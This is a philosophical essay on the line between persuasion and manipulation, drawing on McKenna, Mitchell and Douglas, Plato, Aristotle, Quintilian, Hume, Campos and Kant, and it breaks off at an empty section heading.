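# Persuasion as a Virtue and as a Threat to Autonomy: Where Rational Influence Becomes Manipulation

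## Persuasion, manipulation and autonomy: the terms of the dispute

To persuade someone is to change their attitudes intentionally, through communication that leaves them some freedom to refuse. Parents, advertisers, politicians and friends all do it, and writers since Aristotle have taught people how to do it well. One tradition treats eloquence as a virtue, meaning the skill of speaking or writing in a way that an audience understands and finds moving. Another distrusts this skill, on the grounds that someone very good at influencing people, or a product built to influence its users, can leave them with beliefs and choices that are not really their own. The ordinary word for this kind of influence is manipulation.

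Until recently, philosophers wrote little about manipulation for its own sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), it came up mostly in fields where consent matters, because people commonly think that manipulation invalidates consent. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King's 1986 book on informed consent in medicine contains one of the earliest sustained discussions. Arguments over advertising, online platforms and nudges (changes to how a choice is presented that steer people without removing options) have since widened the subject. Philosophers still do not agree on what manipulation is, though persuasion and coercion, the terms on either side of it, are better defined.

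### Persuasion and rational persuasion

McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, follows the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe in defining persuasion as a successful and intentional effort to influence someone's mental state through communication, where that person (the target) has "some measure of freedom". The mental state may be a belief or an intention, as philosophers usually have in mind. It may also be an attitude in the psychologist's broader sense, a favourable or unfavourable evaluation that can rest on feeling as well as belief.

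Each part of the definition excludes something. A persuader who fails has only tried to persuade, and a speaker who changes a mind by accident has not persuaded anyone. Worthington's textbook chapter *What is Persuasion?* illustrates the other parts with roommates. Stealing a roommate's textbook is not persuading her to lend it, and pushing someone down the stairs is not persuading them to go down and clean the kitchen. O'Keefe derived the definition from what the clearest cases have in common, so it does not settle unclear ones. Worthington's example of an unclear case is a threat to evict the roommate unless she hands over the book, since she could still refuse and risk eviction.

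The clause about freedom therefore matters a great deal. McKenna reads it as excluding coercion, indoctrination and manipulation, on the ground that all three bypass the target's freedom, but offers no theory of what that freedom is. If it is only the ability to refuse, the clause excludes too little. A parent whose child nags for an ice cream can say no, yet many people would still call the nagging manipulative. So either the freedom in question is more than the ability to refuse, or some manipulation is also persuasion.

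Rational persuasion is narrower and easier to pin down. Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, give four conditions. A persuader, A, rationally persuades a target, B, to adopt an attitude if:

1. A causes B to adopt the attitude;
2. A does this only by giving B reasons for it;
3. B adopts it because B recognises at least some of those reasons;
4. A intends all of this.

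Suppose, as in an example of McKenna's, that A gives B arguments for higher taxes and B comes to favour higher taxes because of them. If A intended this, A has rationally persuaded B. Now suppose the conversation only prompts B to read about taxation, and B is convinced by considerations that A never mentioned. Then the third condition fails, and A has caused B's change of mind without rationally persuading B.

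Under the second condition, Mitchell and Douglas exclude threats and bribes. Both do in one sense supply a reason to comply, but the person who threatens or bribes creates that practical reason in order to produce the attitude. Mitchell and Douglas are more lenient about evidence, and are willing to count a meteorologist's announcement of rain as rational persuasion even though the announcement itself creates new evidence. A reason in their sense must also be a fact that counts in favour of the attitude, so someone who gets another person to drink poison by calling it water has given no reason to drink it. The persuader need not be neutral. A climate scientist may lay out the evidence on both sides with the aim of converting a sceptic, confident that most of it supports one side.

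Mitchell and Douglas claim only that the four conditions are jointly sufficient for rational persuasion, so persuasion that fails some of them may still be rational. They also count a reason as given only when the persuader states it explicitly. They keep the account narrow on purpose, because they go on to argue that even uncontroversial rational persuasion can be wrong. McKenna thinks the restriction to stated reasons leaves out too much for a general account. A film might show the horrors of factory farming with hardly any narration. Its makers give viewers moral reasons without putting them into words, and a viewer who changes their mind as a result may be responding just as rationally as the reader of an argument. Whether the persuader used rational means is therefore a separate question from whether the target's change of mind was rational.

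### Between reasons and force

Coercion is getting someone to act by force, or by a threat that leaves no reasonable alternative. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, say it requires incentives so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them. Bioethicists commonly place rational persuasion at one end of a scale and coercion at the other. *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* describes their usual typology, in which manipulation means everything in between.

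Faden, Beauchamp and King give a case from the middle of the scale. A physician wants a patient to take a drug and makes clear that a refusal will be upsetting. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course but takes it anyway to stay on good terms with the physician. Refusing would have been awkward but far from impossible. The patient has neither followed a medical reason nor faced a threat that no reasonable person could resist.

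The scale is useful as a rough guide, but "everything in between" is too broad a definition of manipulation. A candidate who dresses up for a job interview is trying to influence the interviewer by something other than reasons, since one smart outfit is poor evidence of what a person is like from day to day. Yet it would be odd to call this manipulation. Most people use the word more narrowly and with disapproval, to mean influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and is also in some way objectionable. Philosophers disagree about what makes it objectionable. Some point to concealment, others to the mistakes that the target makes or to the manipulator's attitude, and a few deny that manipulation is objectionable as such.

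The word "manipulation" also covers two different kinds of influence, which Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, illustrates with a story from the philosopher Joel Rudinow. A man called Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him, and the admitting officer refuses. Smith climbs a water tower and makes a scene. The police talk him down, bring him back and suggest that the clinic keep him overnight, which it does. Smith manipulated the police by changing what they believed about him, and the admitting officer by changing the situation so that refusing him again was no longer workable. Noggle calls the first method psychological manipulation and the second situational manipulation, in which he includes gerrymandering. Disputes about persuasion mainly concern the psychological kind, which also fits Joseph Raz's remark that manipulation leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts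 the way that person reaches decisions".

In debates about free will, "manipulation" means something far more drastic. De Marco and Cyr collect the standard cases in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*. In one, neuroscientists press a button that makes Professor Plum reason so selfishly that he decides to kill someone. In another, psychologists erase the values of Sally, a gentle woman, while she sleeps and implant those of a contented murderer. She wakes with a wish to kill her neighbour, finds on reflection that it agrees with everything she values, and kills him.

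Philosophers use such cases in an argument about determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. Its premises are that Plum and Sally are not responsible for what they did, and that nothing relevant separates them from ordinary people in a deterministic world. Its conclusion is that those people would not be responsible either. Everyday manipulation involves no rewiring. The child who nags and the doctor who sulks leave the target's character and ability to reason more or less unchanged. Few philosophers have examined how the two kinds of manipulation are related, and it does not follow from Sally's case that someone who gives in to a guilt trip is any less responsible for what they do next.

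### Which influences, and what is wrong with them

Two questions about everyday manipulation are easy to confuse: which influences are manipulative, and when and why manipulation is wrong. The Stanford entry on manipulation calls the first the identification question and the second the evaluation question.

How we define manipulation limits what we can say about when it is wrong, and vice versa. Suppose someone defines manipulation as all influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and adds that manipulation is always wrong. Then, coercion aside, nobody may ever influence anyone except by giving reasons, which rules out even wearing a suit to a job interview to make a good impression. Few people would accept that, so either the definition or the claim that manipulation is always wrong has to change. One could instead make manipulation wrong by definition, as "murder" means wrongful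 killing. Allen Wood argues against this because a moral argument works better when it identifies facts about a situation that give grounds for condemning it, and a word that already means something is wrong can't help with that. Most philosophers share Wood's preference.

People who think manipulation is wrong disagree about whether it is absolutely wrong or only pro tanto wrong. An act is pro tanto wrong if it is wrong in one respect, though other considerations may justify it overall. Mitchell and Douglas describe such an act as impermissible unless a stronger reason defeats the case against it. The standard example is an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden. Someone who thinks manipulation is absolutely wrong must condemn the interrogator, however many lives are at stake. On the pro tanto view, the interrogator may have been right to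 do it, but there was still a reason against it, so getting the answer honestly would have been better if that was possible.

A weaker position treats manipulation as only prima facie wrong, meaning there is a presumption against it that some situations cancel altogether. If the bomb cancels the presumption, the interrogator has no moral reason even to prefer the honest method. Marcia Baron combines the two positions. On such a view, a feint in a football match is not wrong at all, because trickery is part of the game everyone is playing. When nothing like that cancels the presumption, manipulation is pro tanto wrong, but a great enough good may still outweigh it.

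### Autonomy

The most common explanation of why manipulation is wrong, when it is, appeals to autonomy, a person's capacity to govern their own life by their own values and choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), accounts of autonomy usually require that a person be competent, meaning able to reason and exercise self-control, and that the values they act on be authentically theirs. Philosophers also distinguish basic autonomy, the standing of a responsible adult who can speak for themselves, from an ideal of complete authenticity that perhaps nobody attains. An advertisement may leave a shopper short of the ideal without affecting her basic autonomy, so a critic who says that advertising threatens autonomy should specify which of the two is at risk.

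The most influential account of authenticity comes from Harry Frankfurt. People have desires about their own desires. A smoker may crave a cigarette and wish that the craving did not move them to act. For Frankfurt, people act autonomously when the desire that moves them is one they want to be moved by. Critics reply that this endorsement may be no more authentic than the desire, since oppression or manipulation can shape people's reflective judgments as easily as their cravings. Checking the endorsement against a further endorsement only starts a regress. Sally passes Frankfurt's test, because she reflects on her murderous wish and finds it wholly in keeping with her values. John Christman and Alfred Mele therefore also require that the person came by those values in an acceptable way. Frankfurt rejected this requirement, holding that the origin of the conditions behind a choice makes no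 difference to how autonomous it is. Much of the worry about manipulation presupposes that he was wrong about this. But anyone who sides with Christman and Mele must say which ways of acquiring values are acceptable, which is hard because everyone gets their values partly from other people.

Epistemic autonomy, the counterpart for belief, is a person's capacity to form beliefs by their own reasoning about the evidence. Matheson and Lougheed's *Introduction* to a collection on the subject sets out how differently philosophers understand it. Elizabeth Fricker describes a supposedly ideal thinker who takes nobody's word for anything, but argues that a human being who tried to live like that would be paranoid or irrational. John Hardwig agrees, arguing that a person who refused to rely on others would end up with crude and untested beliefs. *Why Think for Yourself?* (Matheson 2022) describes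 a conflict of values, because a person who cares about the truth should take the best available route to it, and that is typically not thinking for oneself. T. M. Scanlon's version is more livable because it allows autonomous people to rely on others' judgment, provided that they have independent reasons for trusting it and weigh it against contrary evidence. By that standard, a patient who believes a doctor on good grounds remains autonomous, and a persuader threatens epistemic autonomy only by interfering with the target's judgment about whom and what to trust.

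### Four test cases

The following cases are useful for testing any proposed line between persuasion and manipulation. The first three come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, and the last is adapted from McKenna.

- A surgeon who thinks an operation is the best choice tells the patient that 90% of people survive it, and does not say that 10% die. The two figures state the same fact, but some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose the operation when they hear the first.
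- A group of adolescents openly presses a friend to smoke. They tell no lies and make no secret of what they want, and the friend knows that refusing will cost their approval.
- A health warning shows damaged lungs to smokers who already know that smoking damages the lungs. The picture gives them no new information and works on their feelings.
- A historian argues for the virtues of a favourite statesman and cites only true facts. One further fact, also true, would count against the statesman, and the historian leaves it out.

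## The view that eloquence is a virtue

Much of the case for calling eloquence a virtue began as a reply to Plato, who thought most public speaking was a kind of flattery.

### Plato's challenge

In Plato's *Gorgias*, a dialogue from the early fourth century BC, Socrates questions Gorgias, a famous teacher of rhetoric, the art of persuasive speech. Gorgias calls rhetoric the greatest good because it brings people freedom and gives a speaker power over fellow citizens. As proof, he describes visiting the sick with his brother, a doctor. When the doctor could not persuade patients to take medicine or to let him cut or cauterise them, Gorgias could, although he was not a doctor himself. He adds that if an orator and a doctor competed before an assembly for the post of city physician, the orator would win.

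Socrates uses Gorgias's boast against him. He gets Gorgias to agree that learning something differs from believing it, since beliefs can be false and knowledge cannot. A teacher of arithmetic persuades pupils and leaves them with knowledge. An orator who speaks to a large jury about right and wrong has too little time to teach them anything so important, so he can only make them believe. Socrates then asks who finds the orator more convincing than the doctor. Other doctors would not, so it must be people who know no medicine. The orator therefore does not need to know the truth about any subject, only "some device of persuasion", in W. R. M. Lamb's 1925 translation, that makes him look better informed than the experts to people who don't know the subject. Gorgias calls this a great convenience.

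Later in the conversation Socrates denies that rhetoric is an art, and compares it with cookery. A doctor studies the body and can explain why a treatment works, whereas a cook has learned by practice what people enjoy. Yet if the two had to compete before a jury of children over which foods are wholesome, the doctor would starve. Socrates says that rhetoric is to justice what cookery is to medicine, because it looks like care for the soul but is only a knack for pleasing people.

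This challenge combines two complaints, that orators do not know what is good for their audience and that they do not aim at it. Either can be true of a speaker without the other. A politician may know what would help voters but still tell them what they want to hear, or may want to help them without knowing how.

Later in the *Gorgias*, however, Plato has Socrates describe a noble rhetoric, in which the speaker tries to make the citizens' souls as good as possible and says what is best whether or not they enjoy hearing it. Socrates adds that nobody has ever seen an example. Renaud, in *Dialectic as True Rhetoric in Plato's Gorgias*, lists this among the dialogue's apparent contradictions and points out that the true rhetoric looks much like Socrates's own habit of refuting people in conversation. Dow, in *What is True Rhetoric*, argues that Socrates rejects all, or nearly all, speechmaking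 to assemblies that vote on public business. If Renaud and Dow are right, the good persuader of the *Gorgias* is hardly an orator in the ordinary sense.

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates describes rhetoric as an art of leading the soul with words, in private conversation as much as in courts and assemblies. To practise it properly, a speaker must know the truth about the subject, and must also know the different kinds of soul and of speech in order to fit one to the other. This knowledge makes rhetoric more than a knack, because the speaker can explain why a speech works on a given listener. But knowing which words move which people would also help a manipulator. On this account, the good persuader and the manipulator may share a technique and differ only in that the persuader knows the truth and cares about the listener.

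### Aristotle's reply

Aristotle wrote a handbook on rhetoric, which his teacher Plato had treated as a knack. Rorty (2011), in *Aristotle on the Virtues of Rhetoric*, describes how Aristotle looks at what the most successful speakers do, works out why it succeeds, and turns the results into rules of thumb that a teacher can pass on. For Aristotle, rhetoric is the art of finding the available means of persuasion.

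The *Rhetoric* names three such means: the argument itself, the character that the speech reveals, and the state of mind that it creates in the audience. Aberdein's *Was Aristotle a Virtue Argumentation Theorist?* quotes the relevant passages at length. The speaker's arguments usually leave listeners to supply some of the premises.

Aristotle calls character almost the strongest proof, especially on questions where nobody can be exact and opinions differ. He reasons that people give bad advice because they are foolish and have the wrong opinions, because they are wicked and hide the right ones, or because they do not care enough about us to say what they know. A speaker who shows good sense, virtue and goodwill gives us reason to think that none of these applies. When we cannot check the advice, it is reasonable to look for signs of these qualities. A listener who does so can also meet Scanlon's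 standard for autonomy, by having independent reasons to trust the speaker.

Appeals to emotion are harder to defend, and it is not obvious why Aristotle teaches speakers how to make them. At the start of the *Rhetoric* he complains that they warp a jury's judgement. Later he observes that a defendant seems innocent, or nearly so, to a juror who likes him, and the opposite to one who hates him.

Aristotle defines anger as a painful desire for revenge on a particular person for what looks like a slight, and fear as pain at the thought of coming harm. Each emotion is thus in part a judgement about the situation, which the facts may or may not support. An angry juror thinks that the defendant has wronged someone, and a frightened assembly thinks that danger is close. Suppose a prosecutor wants a jury to be angry with a guardian accused of robbing an orphan. She has to show them what he took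 and from whom. If he did take it, their anger fits what happened, and a juror who heard the evidence and felt nothing might have failed to see how serious it was. Pity for the guardian's own children, by contrast, has no bearing on whether he is guilty.

Scholars dispute how much of this is Aristotle's considered theory. Rorty reads the definitions as a summary of popular psychology for speakers to use, while William Fortenbaugh and George Kennedy take them as his own account of the emotions. On either reading, the definitions explain how a speaker can produce a feeling by changing what listeners think has happened or is about to happen. But the feeling may be out of proportion. Even if the guardian really did rob the orphan of a small sum, a gifted prosecutor could make the jury angry enough to ruin him.

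Aristotle answers the complaint about knowledge more optimistically. He holds that people have enough natural feeling for the truth to reach it most of the time, and that what is true and better is usually easier to prove and more persuasive. If the just side loses in court, its speakers probably argued badly, so honest people have a reason to study rhetoric. On this view, a jury may end up with mere belief, as Socrates said, but the belief will tend to be true when both sides speak well. Rorty stresses that truth is the best persuader under ideal conditions, and that real conditions often favour something else. Experiments can partly settle how much of an advantage truth has.

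Aristotle also admits that people can misuse rhetoric, as they can every good thing except virtue. This exception makes it hard to cite him in support of the view that eloquence is a virtue. If nobody can misuse a virtue, and Cleon, the Athenian politician whom Thucydides describes, could use eloquence for bad ends, then eloquence is not a virtue.

Philippa Foot found another test in Aristotle and Aquinas, and *Virtue in Argument* (Aberdein, 2010) applies it to arguing. A deliberate mistake counts less against a person's skill than an accidental one, but more against their virtue. A skateboarder who falls off on purpose shows no lack of skill, but someone who deliberately leaves a friend to walk home in the rain is worse than someone who forgot to collect them. An orator who bores an audience on purpose is no worse an orator for it, so by this test too, eloquence is a skill.

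### What practical wisdom adds

Rorty accepts that the skill of persuasion is not a virtue by itself but argues that it is part of one, practical wisdom. In Aristotle's ethics, practical wisdom is the ability to deliberate well about what to do, combined with a desire for the right things. It differs from understanding, which produces judgements but does not guide action. A vicious general can understand a battlefield perfectly, but a wise person uses the same sort of intelligence for good ends, at the right time and for the right reason. A wise person also knows, for example, how to tell indignant speech from hate speech.

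A wise person in public life must be able to persuade, because someone who sees what the city should do and cannot convince anybody is, in Rorty's phrase, "tragically helpless". But a brilliant persuader may have no wisdom, as Cleon shows. Rorty thinks that even courage is suspect in a person without practical wisdom, and eloquence resembles courage in this respect.

This rules out the demagogue but gives much less guidance on what a good person may do to persuade others. Rorty's list of the skills a persuader needs begins with knowing one's aims and understanding the audience's hopes and fears, but it also includes dramatic silences and the use of impressive architecture to affect people's mood. A marble hall is not a reason for a policy, so a speaker who relies on its effect has gone beyond rational persuasion as Mitchell and Douglas define it. Rorty also says that the wise sometimes choose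 not to give the most truthful argument, and that a persuader who offers "shoddy and questionable considerations" is less culpable when the cause is good. Perhaps a wise person would do this only when it was right. But then we use practical wisdom to judge when manipulation is justified, and we still need another way to recognise manipulation. The audience might also object to being persuaded this way, even if they agreed with the cause.

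### Must an orator be a good person?

Quintilian, who taught rhetoric in Rome in the first century AD, tried to make skill in oratory inseparable from goodness. In the *Institutio Oratoria*, which Harold Butler translated in 1920–22, he adopts Marcus Cato's definition of an orator as "a good man, skilled in speaking". If that is correct, nobody can misuse oratory, and Cleon was a clever speaker but not an orator. But does Quintilian argue for this definition, or does he just stipulate it?

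Quintilian defends his claim that an orator must be a good man partly by pointing to the harm eloquence does when it serves crime. He says nature would have been a stepmother to us if her greatest gift did that. This is a good reason to want orators to be virtuous, but it isn't evidence that they are.

Quintilian also argues that a bad man can never be the perfect orator. He supposes that the best and worst of men had the same talent, industry and learning, which he thinks impossible. The better man would then be the better orator, he says, and nothing is perfect if something else is better. But calling the better man the better orator assumes that moral goodness is part of being good at oratory, which is what Quintilian set out to prove. If two surgeons operate equally well and one of them is cruel, we think less of the cruel one as a person, and perhaps avoid him, but we don't think he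 is a worse surgeon.

Quintilian's best argument is psychological. According to the *Institutio Oratoria*, insincerity always shows, and even the most eloquent speaker begins to stumble when his words contradict his thoughts. Likewise, the person best able to give soldiers courage before a battle is one who feels it himself. The argument makes an empirical claim, so his thesis is more than a stipulation. But it is hard to believe that insincerity always shows, given how many people swindlers deceive. Even if it did, that would not establish his thesis, because a sincere person, such as a fanatic, need not be good.

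Elsewhere Quintilian writes that no one can be a true orator without being good, and "even if he could be, I would not have it so". He would therefore keep the thesis even if all the arguments for it failed. It is best understood as an ideal for a school of rhetoric, and it has some force as one, since it implies that teachers should not train gifted but unscrupulous students. It does not help a listener decide whether to trust a fluent stranger. Wood's objection to making manipulation wrong by definition applies here as well.

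The definition also leaves open what the good man may do with his skill. Aberdein notes with some disapproval that Quintilian allows well-meaning orators to use methods that "bear a close resemblance to fraud".

### Hume: eloquence as an agreeable quality

In *Of natural abilities*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argues that eloquence is a virtue without assuming that eloquent people are good. On his account, a quality of mind is a virtue if it pleases us when we consider someone's character and leads us to love or esteem that person. A quality can please us by being useful or immediately agreeable, either to its possessor or to others. Hume counts good sense as a virtue because it is useful to the person who has it, and wit and eloquence because other people enjoy them at once. He even includes cleanliness.

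The obvious objection is that eloquence is a talent. We admire people for talents, but it seems odd to give them moral credit for something they were born with. Hume replies that constancy, fortitude and greatness of mind are just as involuntary, though every moralist calls them virtues, and that a person with a naturally bad temper can hardly get rid of it. He also asks why virtue should have to be voluntary when beauty does not. He suggests that moralists separate virtues from talents because praise and punishment can make people act more justly but cannot make them cleverer. The objection is also weaker against eloquence than against intelligence, since Quintilian and others made a living teaching eloquence.

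*Hume on Talents and Moral Virtues* (2021) instead locates Hume's mistake in the idea that being agreeable to others is enough to make a quality a virtue. All the agreeable qualities Hume lists are also useful. The chapter therefore argues that it is more reasonable to trace their moral worth to usefulness alone and to treat our pleasure in them as a separate, nonmoral admiration. Hume could then have kept talents and virtues apart. This account fits how it feels to enjoy a speech by someone we distrust. But the change might not exclude eloquence, which is extremely useful to the person who has it, as Gorgias pointed out. Excluding it would require counting only usefulness to other people, and even then much eloquence would qualify.

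A speech that stirs up a massacre may delight its audience, and on Hume's account the quality that delights them is a virtue. He can reply that we should judge each quality separately, admiring the speaker's eloquence while condemning his cruelty and blaming it for the deaths. Hume says something close to this when he writes that great abilities win our esteem unless other parts of the person's character make him odious. Yet he also says that abilities give a person weight, so that his enmity matters more. A cruel man who speaks brilliantly can harm a country, when without that ability he might harm only his household. Eloquence helps explain the harm, so it is odd to leave it out when we assign the blame.

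Another reply is that eloquence stops being agreeable once we see what it is used for. Some people who know how a demagogue's career ended cannot enjoy recordings of his speeches. If that reaction is common, eloquence used for inhumane ends loses the agreeableness that made it a virtue. The people the speech deceives still enjoy it, though. Hume would presumably tell us to judge it from a general point of view rather than as members of the crowd. But a spectator who considers the consequences is already asking whether the eloquence is useful, and will approve of it only when it does good.

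Hume's psychology gives a further reason for caution. He argues in the *Treatise* that a believed idea strikes the mind more forcefully than a merely imagined one. Experience normally supplies this force, but vivid language can too, sometimes more strongly. An eloquent speaker can therefore produce conviction that the evidence does not warrant, which was Plato's complaint. Hume adds that speakers are often carried away by their own performance, so Quintilian's sincere orator may believe what he says only because he has said it well.

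### Benevolent persuasiveness

Like Quintilian, Campos (2023), in *Doing Good with Words*, makes a good aim part of the virtue, but specifies what that aim is. Campos distinguishes ordinary persuasiveness, which is success in getting someone to want something or accept an idea, from benevolent persuasiveness, which is the disposition to use speech to give other people understanding, for their sake and for the good of the community. Campos bases the idea loosely on the Confucian virtue of *ren*, or humaneness, which involves helping others advance as far as one has advanced oneself.

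Campos holds that understanding is more than knowing that something is true, and that it comes with the ability to articulate reasons. People who sort chicks by sex may know which are female without being able to say how they know. But it would be strange to say that someone understands the American Civil War if they cannot explain anything about it.

Her main example compares three opponents of slavery in eighteenth-century America.

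John Woolman, a Quaker shopkeeper from New Jersey, travelled through the South in 1757 and talked to fellow Quakers who held slaves. One argued that the slave trade rescued Africans from misery at home. Woolman answered that people who had brought them over out of compassion would treat them as guests. Another claimed that black people were descended from Cain and bore his mark. Woolman pointed out that, according to the Bible, only Noah's family survived the flood, so Cain's line had ended. By the end of 1758 many Quakers had agreed to a rule to treat as offenders any members who insisted on trading slaves.

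Benjamin Lay, also a Quaker, preferred to shock people. In 1738 he walked into a meeting dressed as a soldier, made a furious speech, and stabbed a Bible in which he had hidden a bladder of red juice. The juice splashed the people beside him, and he told them it stood for the blood on their hands. Another time he stood barefoot in the snow outside a meetinghouse. When other Quakers urged him to come in, he accused them of pitying him but not the half-dressed slaves in their fields.

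John Adams, the second president, never owned a slave and said so when abolitionists wrote to him in 1801. But he did not try to change the minds of people who disagreed, and he and his friend Thomas Jefferson avoided the subject.

Campos credits all three men with courage, honesty and some power to persuade. She thinks only Woolman had benevolent persuasiveness, because he wanted slaveholders to see why slavery was wrong and was willing to lead them to that conclusion from what they already believed. Lay and Adams gave hints, by shock or by example, and left others to work out the rest.

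The contrast with Lay is less sharp than Campos makes it. Lay's remark in the snow contains a good argument from consistency, much like Woolman's reply about guests. But Lay lacked patience. When people resisted, he shocked them again, whereas Woolman answered their next objection. The story also doesn't show that Woolman's method was more effective, because Lay's performance with the Bible came about twenty years earlier and may have helped prepare Woolman's audience.

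The virtue also requires seeing the people one is trying to persuade as what Campos calls fellow epistemic citizens, who have the same basic rights and duties in inquiry as the persuader, even if they currently understand less. Joseph Priestley told Antoine Lavoisier about experiments in which he had produced a puzzling new gas. Lavoisier worked out what it was, named it oxygen, and attacked the old theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. But he never tried to talk Priestley out of that theory, and Priestley believed it until he died. Lavoisier merely lacked the virtue, whereas Voltaire displayed an opposing vice when he ridiculed an essay on mind and body by the future revolutionary Jean-Paul Marat, conveying to Marat that he would never belong among serious thinkers. A man who lectures a woman on her own field makes a different mistake, because he misjudges which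 of them lacks understanding.

That last mistake matters because the benevolent persuader often approaches people who have not asked for help. Campos thinks this is one of the virtue's advantages, since we often do not know what we fail to understand. It also brings the virtue close to paternalism, or interfering with someone's choice or inquiry for their own good. The two differ partly because of the nature of understanding. If I tell you when the next train leaves, you will know. Linda Zagzebski doubts that understanding can be passed on this way, and holds that a teacher can only recreate the conditions that produce it. Others, such as Stephen Grimm, think it can be passed on when the listener has the right concepts. On either view, a persuader who wants understanding has to leave some of the thinking to the listener, which Gorgias had no reason to do because he wanted only his patients'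 agreement.

In a note, however, Campos makes a concession that seems to weaken this safeguard. Giving reasons is not the same as producing understanding, since people can follow an argument step by step and keep their old opinion, or change their minds after a conversation that contained no argument. Campos says the virtue consists above all in bringing about the change, whether or not the speaker gives reasons. She compares it with deep canvassing, a technique in which campaigners offer a story from another perspective because people tend to resist direct argument.

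Requiring eloquence to produce understanding rules out the crudest kinds of manipulation. People who understand something can articulate reasons, so a slaveholder whom Woolman had merely charmed or shamed into agreement would not have gained understanding. Someone won over by McKenna's film about factory farming might well have gained it. But the requirement concerns only whether the target comes to understand, not how. Suppose Woolman had hired an actor to pose as an escaped slave, and the actor's invented story had led a slaveholder to grasp, correctly and in detail, what slavery does to people. The slaveholder would have gained this understanding through deception. We can exclude this case by requiring a virtuous persuader to be honest as well, as Woolman was. Honesty would not exclude a persuader who told only true stories but chose to tell them when the slaveholder was drunk or grieving.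 Campos offers her list of traits as typical marks of the virtue, not as necessary and sufficient conditions, so she has not promised to settle such cases, but anyone who wants to use the virtue to distinguish manipulation from other persuasion has to settle them.

### Citizens as judges

Rhetoric can also be defended for what it asks of the audience. The political theorist Bryan Garsten argues that it engages citizens' judgement, and much in Aristotle supports this. According to the *Rhetoric*, rhetoric aims at a judgement, such as a verdict or a vote, which the audience must make. When a speaker leaves premises unstated, the argument works only if listeners supply them from their own beliefs. A further defence concerns what would replace persuasion. The introduction to *Gorgias and Phaedrus*, a translation of both dialogues, observes that people coordinate in two basic ways, persuasion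 and force. A community that distrusted all rhetoric would have to rely more on force, or leave decisions to people who did not need to convince anyone.

Plato would ask whether the crowd is fit to judge. Aberdein explains that scholars disagree over what Aristotle assumed about the audience. Susan Allard-Nelson argues that rhetoric needs an audience of average people, since an orator could persuade a perfectly wise listener only to do what she would have done anyway. Arash Abizadeh argues that ethical rhetoric seems to need practical wisdom in both speaker and audience. But Abizadeh also holds that the structure of rhetoric tends to produce the judgements that wise deliberation would have reached, so institutions can get things right even when their members have moral failings. Aberdein concludes that the audience may have practical wisdom collectively although its members lack it.

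This would answer Plato if it were true of actual assemblies, but whether it is depends heavily on how they work. Rorty observes that Plato feared poets more than orators, partly because an audience can often question an orator and hear a rebuttal, while a poem leaves it moved and passive. A jury that hears one brilliant speech and nothing from the other side is in much the same position as the poet's audience. So the argument supports open debate between persuaders more than the eloquence of any one of them.

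Virtue theories of argument develop this idea by asking what good arguers are like, on both sides of a discussion. Aberdein adopts four basic virtues from Daniel Cohen: willingness to engage in argument, to listen to others, to modify one's own position, and to question what seems obvious. Cohen places each between two vices. Willingness to listen, for instance, lies between the vices of the Deaf Dogmatist, who ignores every objection, and the Concessionaire, who concedes points needlessly. Aberdein adds qualities from other writers. He keeps sincerity, honour, responsibility and common sense from Quintilian's list, but not eloquence. The closest quality in his own list is "being communicative".

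On this theory, good arguers spread true beliefs. Aberdein points out that the same bad argument can reveal different failings in different people. Someone who uses a word in two senses to deceive shows skill but a lack of virtue. A listener who is fooled and innocently repeats the argument shows a lack of skill and some negligence, because we are responsible for understanding our own arguments.

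The willingness to change one's position is especially useful for assessing persuaders. Campos does not include it in her five traits, though she does list reconsidering one's beliefs among the duties of an epistemic citizen. Persuaders who would accept correction from the target treat the conversation as a shared inquiry, while those who will use whatever works and cannot be persuaded themselves do not, even if their intentions are kind.

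### Telling the virtue from its counterfeit

Socrates called rhetoric the counterfeit of a part of politics, and anyone who thinks a genuine form exists must explain how to recognise it. Aristotle makes this harder in the *Rhetoric*, because he says that speakers persuade by seeming sensible, virtuous and well disposed, and then explains how to seem so. A speaker of bad character can learn to produce any sign of good character that listeners learn to trust. Aristotle could reply, as Aberdein suggests, that a person with practical wisdom would not be fooled. But if Allard-Nelson is right, persuasion also affects that person least, and the rest of us still need another way to tell the genuine form from the counterfeit.

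One possibility is to look at the speaker's record. Aristotle wanted trust to come from the speech itself, not from the speaker's reputation. Aberdein takes this seriously but decides, on balance, that past conduct should count. He quotes Lawrence Powers's warning about a man whose arguments always sound compelling, whether or not his conclusions are true. If we know this about a speaker, being convinced by his latest speech is very weak evidence that he is right, and his eloquence is a reason to check his argument.

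We can use people's records to decide whom to trust, but not to determine whether an honest and well-meaning person is manipulating someone on a particular occasion. A theory of the virtue has to cover that case as well as fraud. Marcia Baron instead describes a vice, manipulativeness.

Gorgias may have manipulated his patients even if they needed the treatment, he wanted only to help them, and they were grateful afterwards. Hume could praise his eloquence, and Rorty could find practical wisdom in it. Campos would want to know whether the patients came to understand why they needed the treatment. But to judge whether Gorgias manipulated them, we would need to know how he persuaded them, and he tells Socrates only that he used rhetoric and nothing else. He may have calmed a panic that was keeping them from thinking about what the doctor had said, or he may have made them ashamed to look like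 cowards in front of a famous visitor.

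## The view that manipulation hides from reason or bypasses it

Immanuel Kant would have objected to orators like Gorgias even if every patient had needed the treatment. In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), he writes that a beautiful poem has always given him pure pleasure, but that reading the best speeches of preachers, members of parliament or Roman orators leaves him with an unpleasant feeling of disapproval. He thinks such speeches move people like machines to judgements on important matters, and that these judgements would carry no weight with them on calm reflection. Kant understands the orator's art as using human weakness for one's own purposes, and he says it deserves no respect, however good those purposes are.

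Kant objects that orators borrow the poet's methods to win listeners over before they can judge the matter for themselves, which takes away the listeners' freedom. He does not object to poets using these methods, because they openly offer a play of the imagination. He also counts eloquence as a fine art, and he admires a speaker who understands the subject, has a rich command of language and cares about what is truly good, which is close to Quintilian's ideal.

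### What manipulation does to a person

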